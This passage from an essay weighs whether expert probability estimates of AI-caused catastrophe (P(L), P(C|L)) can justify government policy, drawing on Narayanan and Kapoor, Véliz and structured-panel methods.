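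The incidents should raise P(L), but they are probably less informative about P(C|L). People's responses to them may turn out to be better evidence about P(C|L), since Carlsmith and his reviewers disagreed most about whether a frightening failure would make people change course. According to insider.gr, OpenAI's chief executive told staff he was open to slowing development, and Anthropic's publicly called for a slowdown and for independent evaluators. This is mildly encouraging, though making statements is much easier than shutting down a profitable system.

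### Do these forecasts rest on any special knowledge?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even to a well-run panel. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good record of relevant forecasts. They argue that forecasters of existential risk from AI have none of these. They read the reasons that the tournament's forecasters gave and concluded that the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

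Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reposted their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in September 2026, when such probabilities were getting far more public attention. In the new introduction, they say that the estimates have become no more rigorous since 2024. They object to governments using these particular estimates, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. If a government restricts the release of open AI models, some companies and users will be worse off, and the government owes them a justification. A panel's estimate of 10% doesn't justify the restriction if the panel can't explain how it reached that number.

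The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar argument in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). She thinks the predictions are so far apart because "we are clueless", and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. The spread shows that most of the forecasters must be wrong, but some could still have good reasons for their predictions. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she must believe there are some grounds for choosing between the numbers.

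The usual reply is that a decision implies a judgement about the probability even when nobody gives a number. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. The measure pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as though the probability is lower than that.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can ignore the question, but it doesn't show that an expert's 10% is better than a guess. In this example, the government only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 0.1%. For some policies, almost every estimate in the debate will fall on the same side of the threshold, but for others the answer will depend on whether one believes the worried experts or the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is hardest to meet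 in those cases.

A number can also leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have missed laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government given a P(C|L) of 40% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered pandemics or for attacks on the power grid.

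The better defence of a structured estimate is that other people can find its mistakes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. For example, readers can question the answer of the expert who went below the baseline because the baseline, the factor and the estimate were all written down. Someone who says "10%" in an interview could have made the same error without anybody noticing.

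A panel on P(C|L) could publish its definitions, its members' separate estimates and their reasons in the same way. A company that objected to a new restriction could then argue that the panel had ignored a way to shut systems down or had used a reference class that didn't fit. But the company couldn't check the final probability against an outcome, so a government that imposed the restriction would have to defend the panel's reasons as well as its number.
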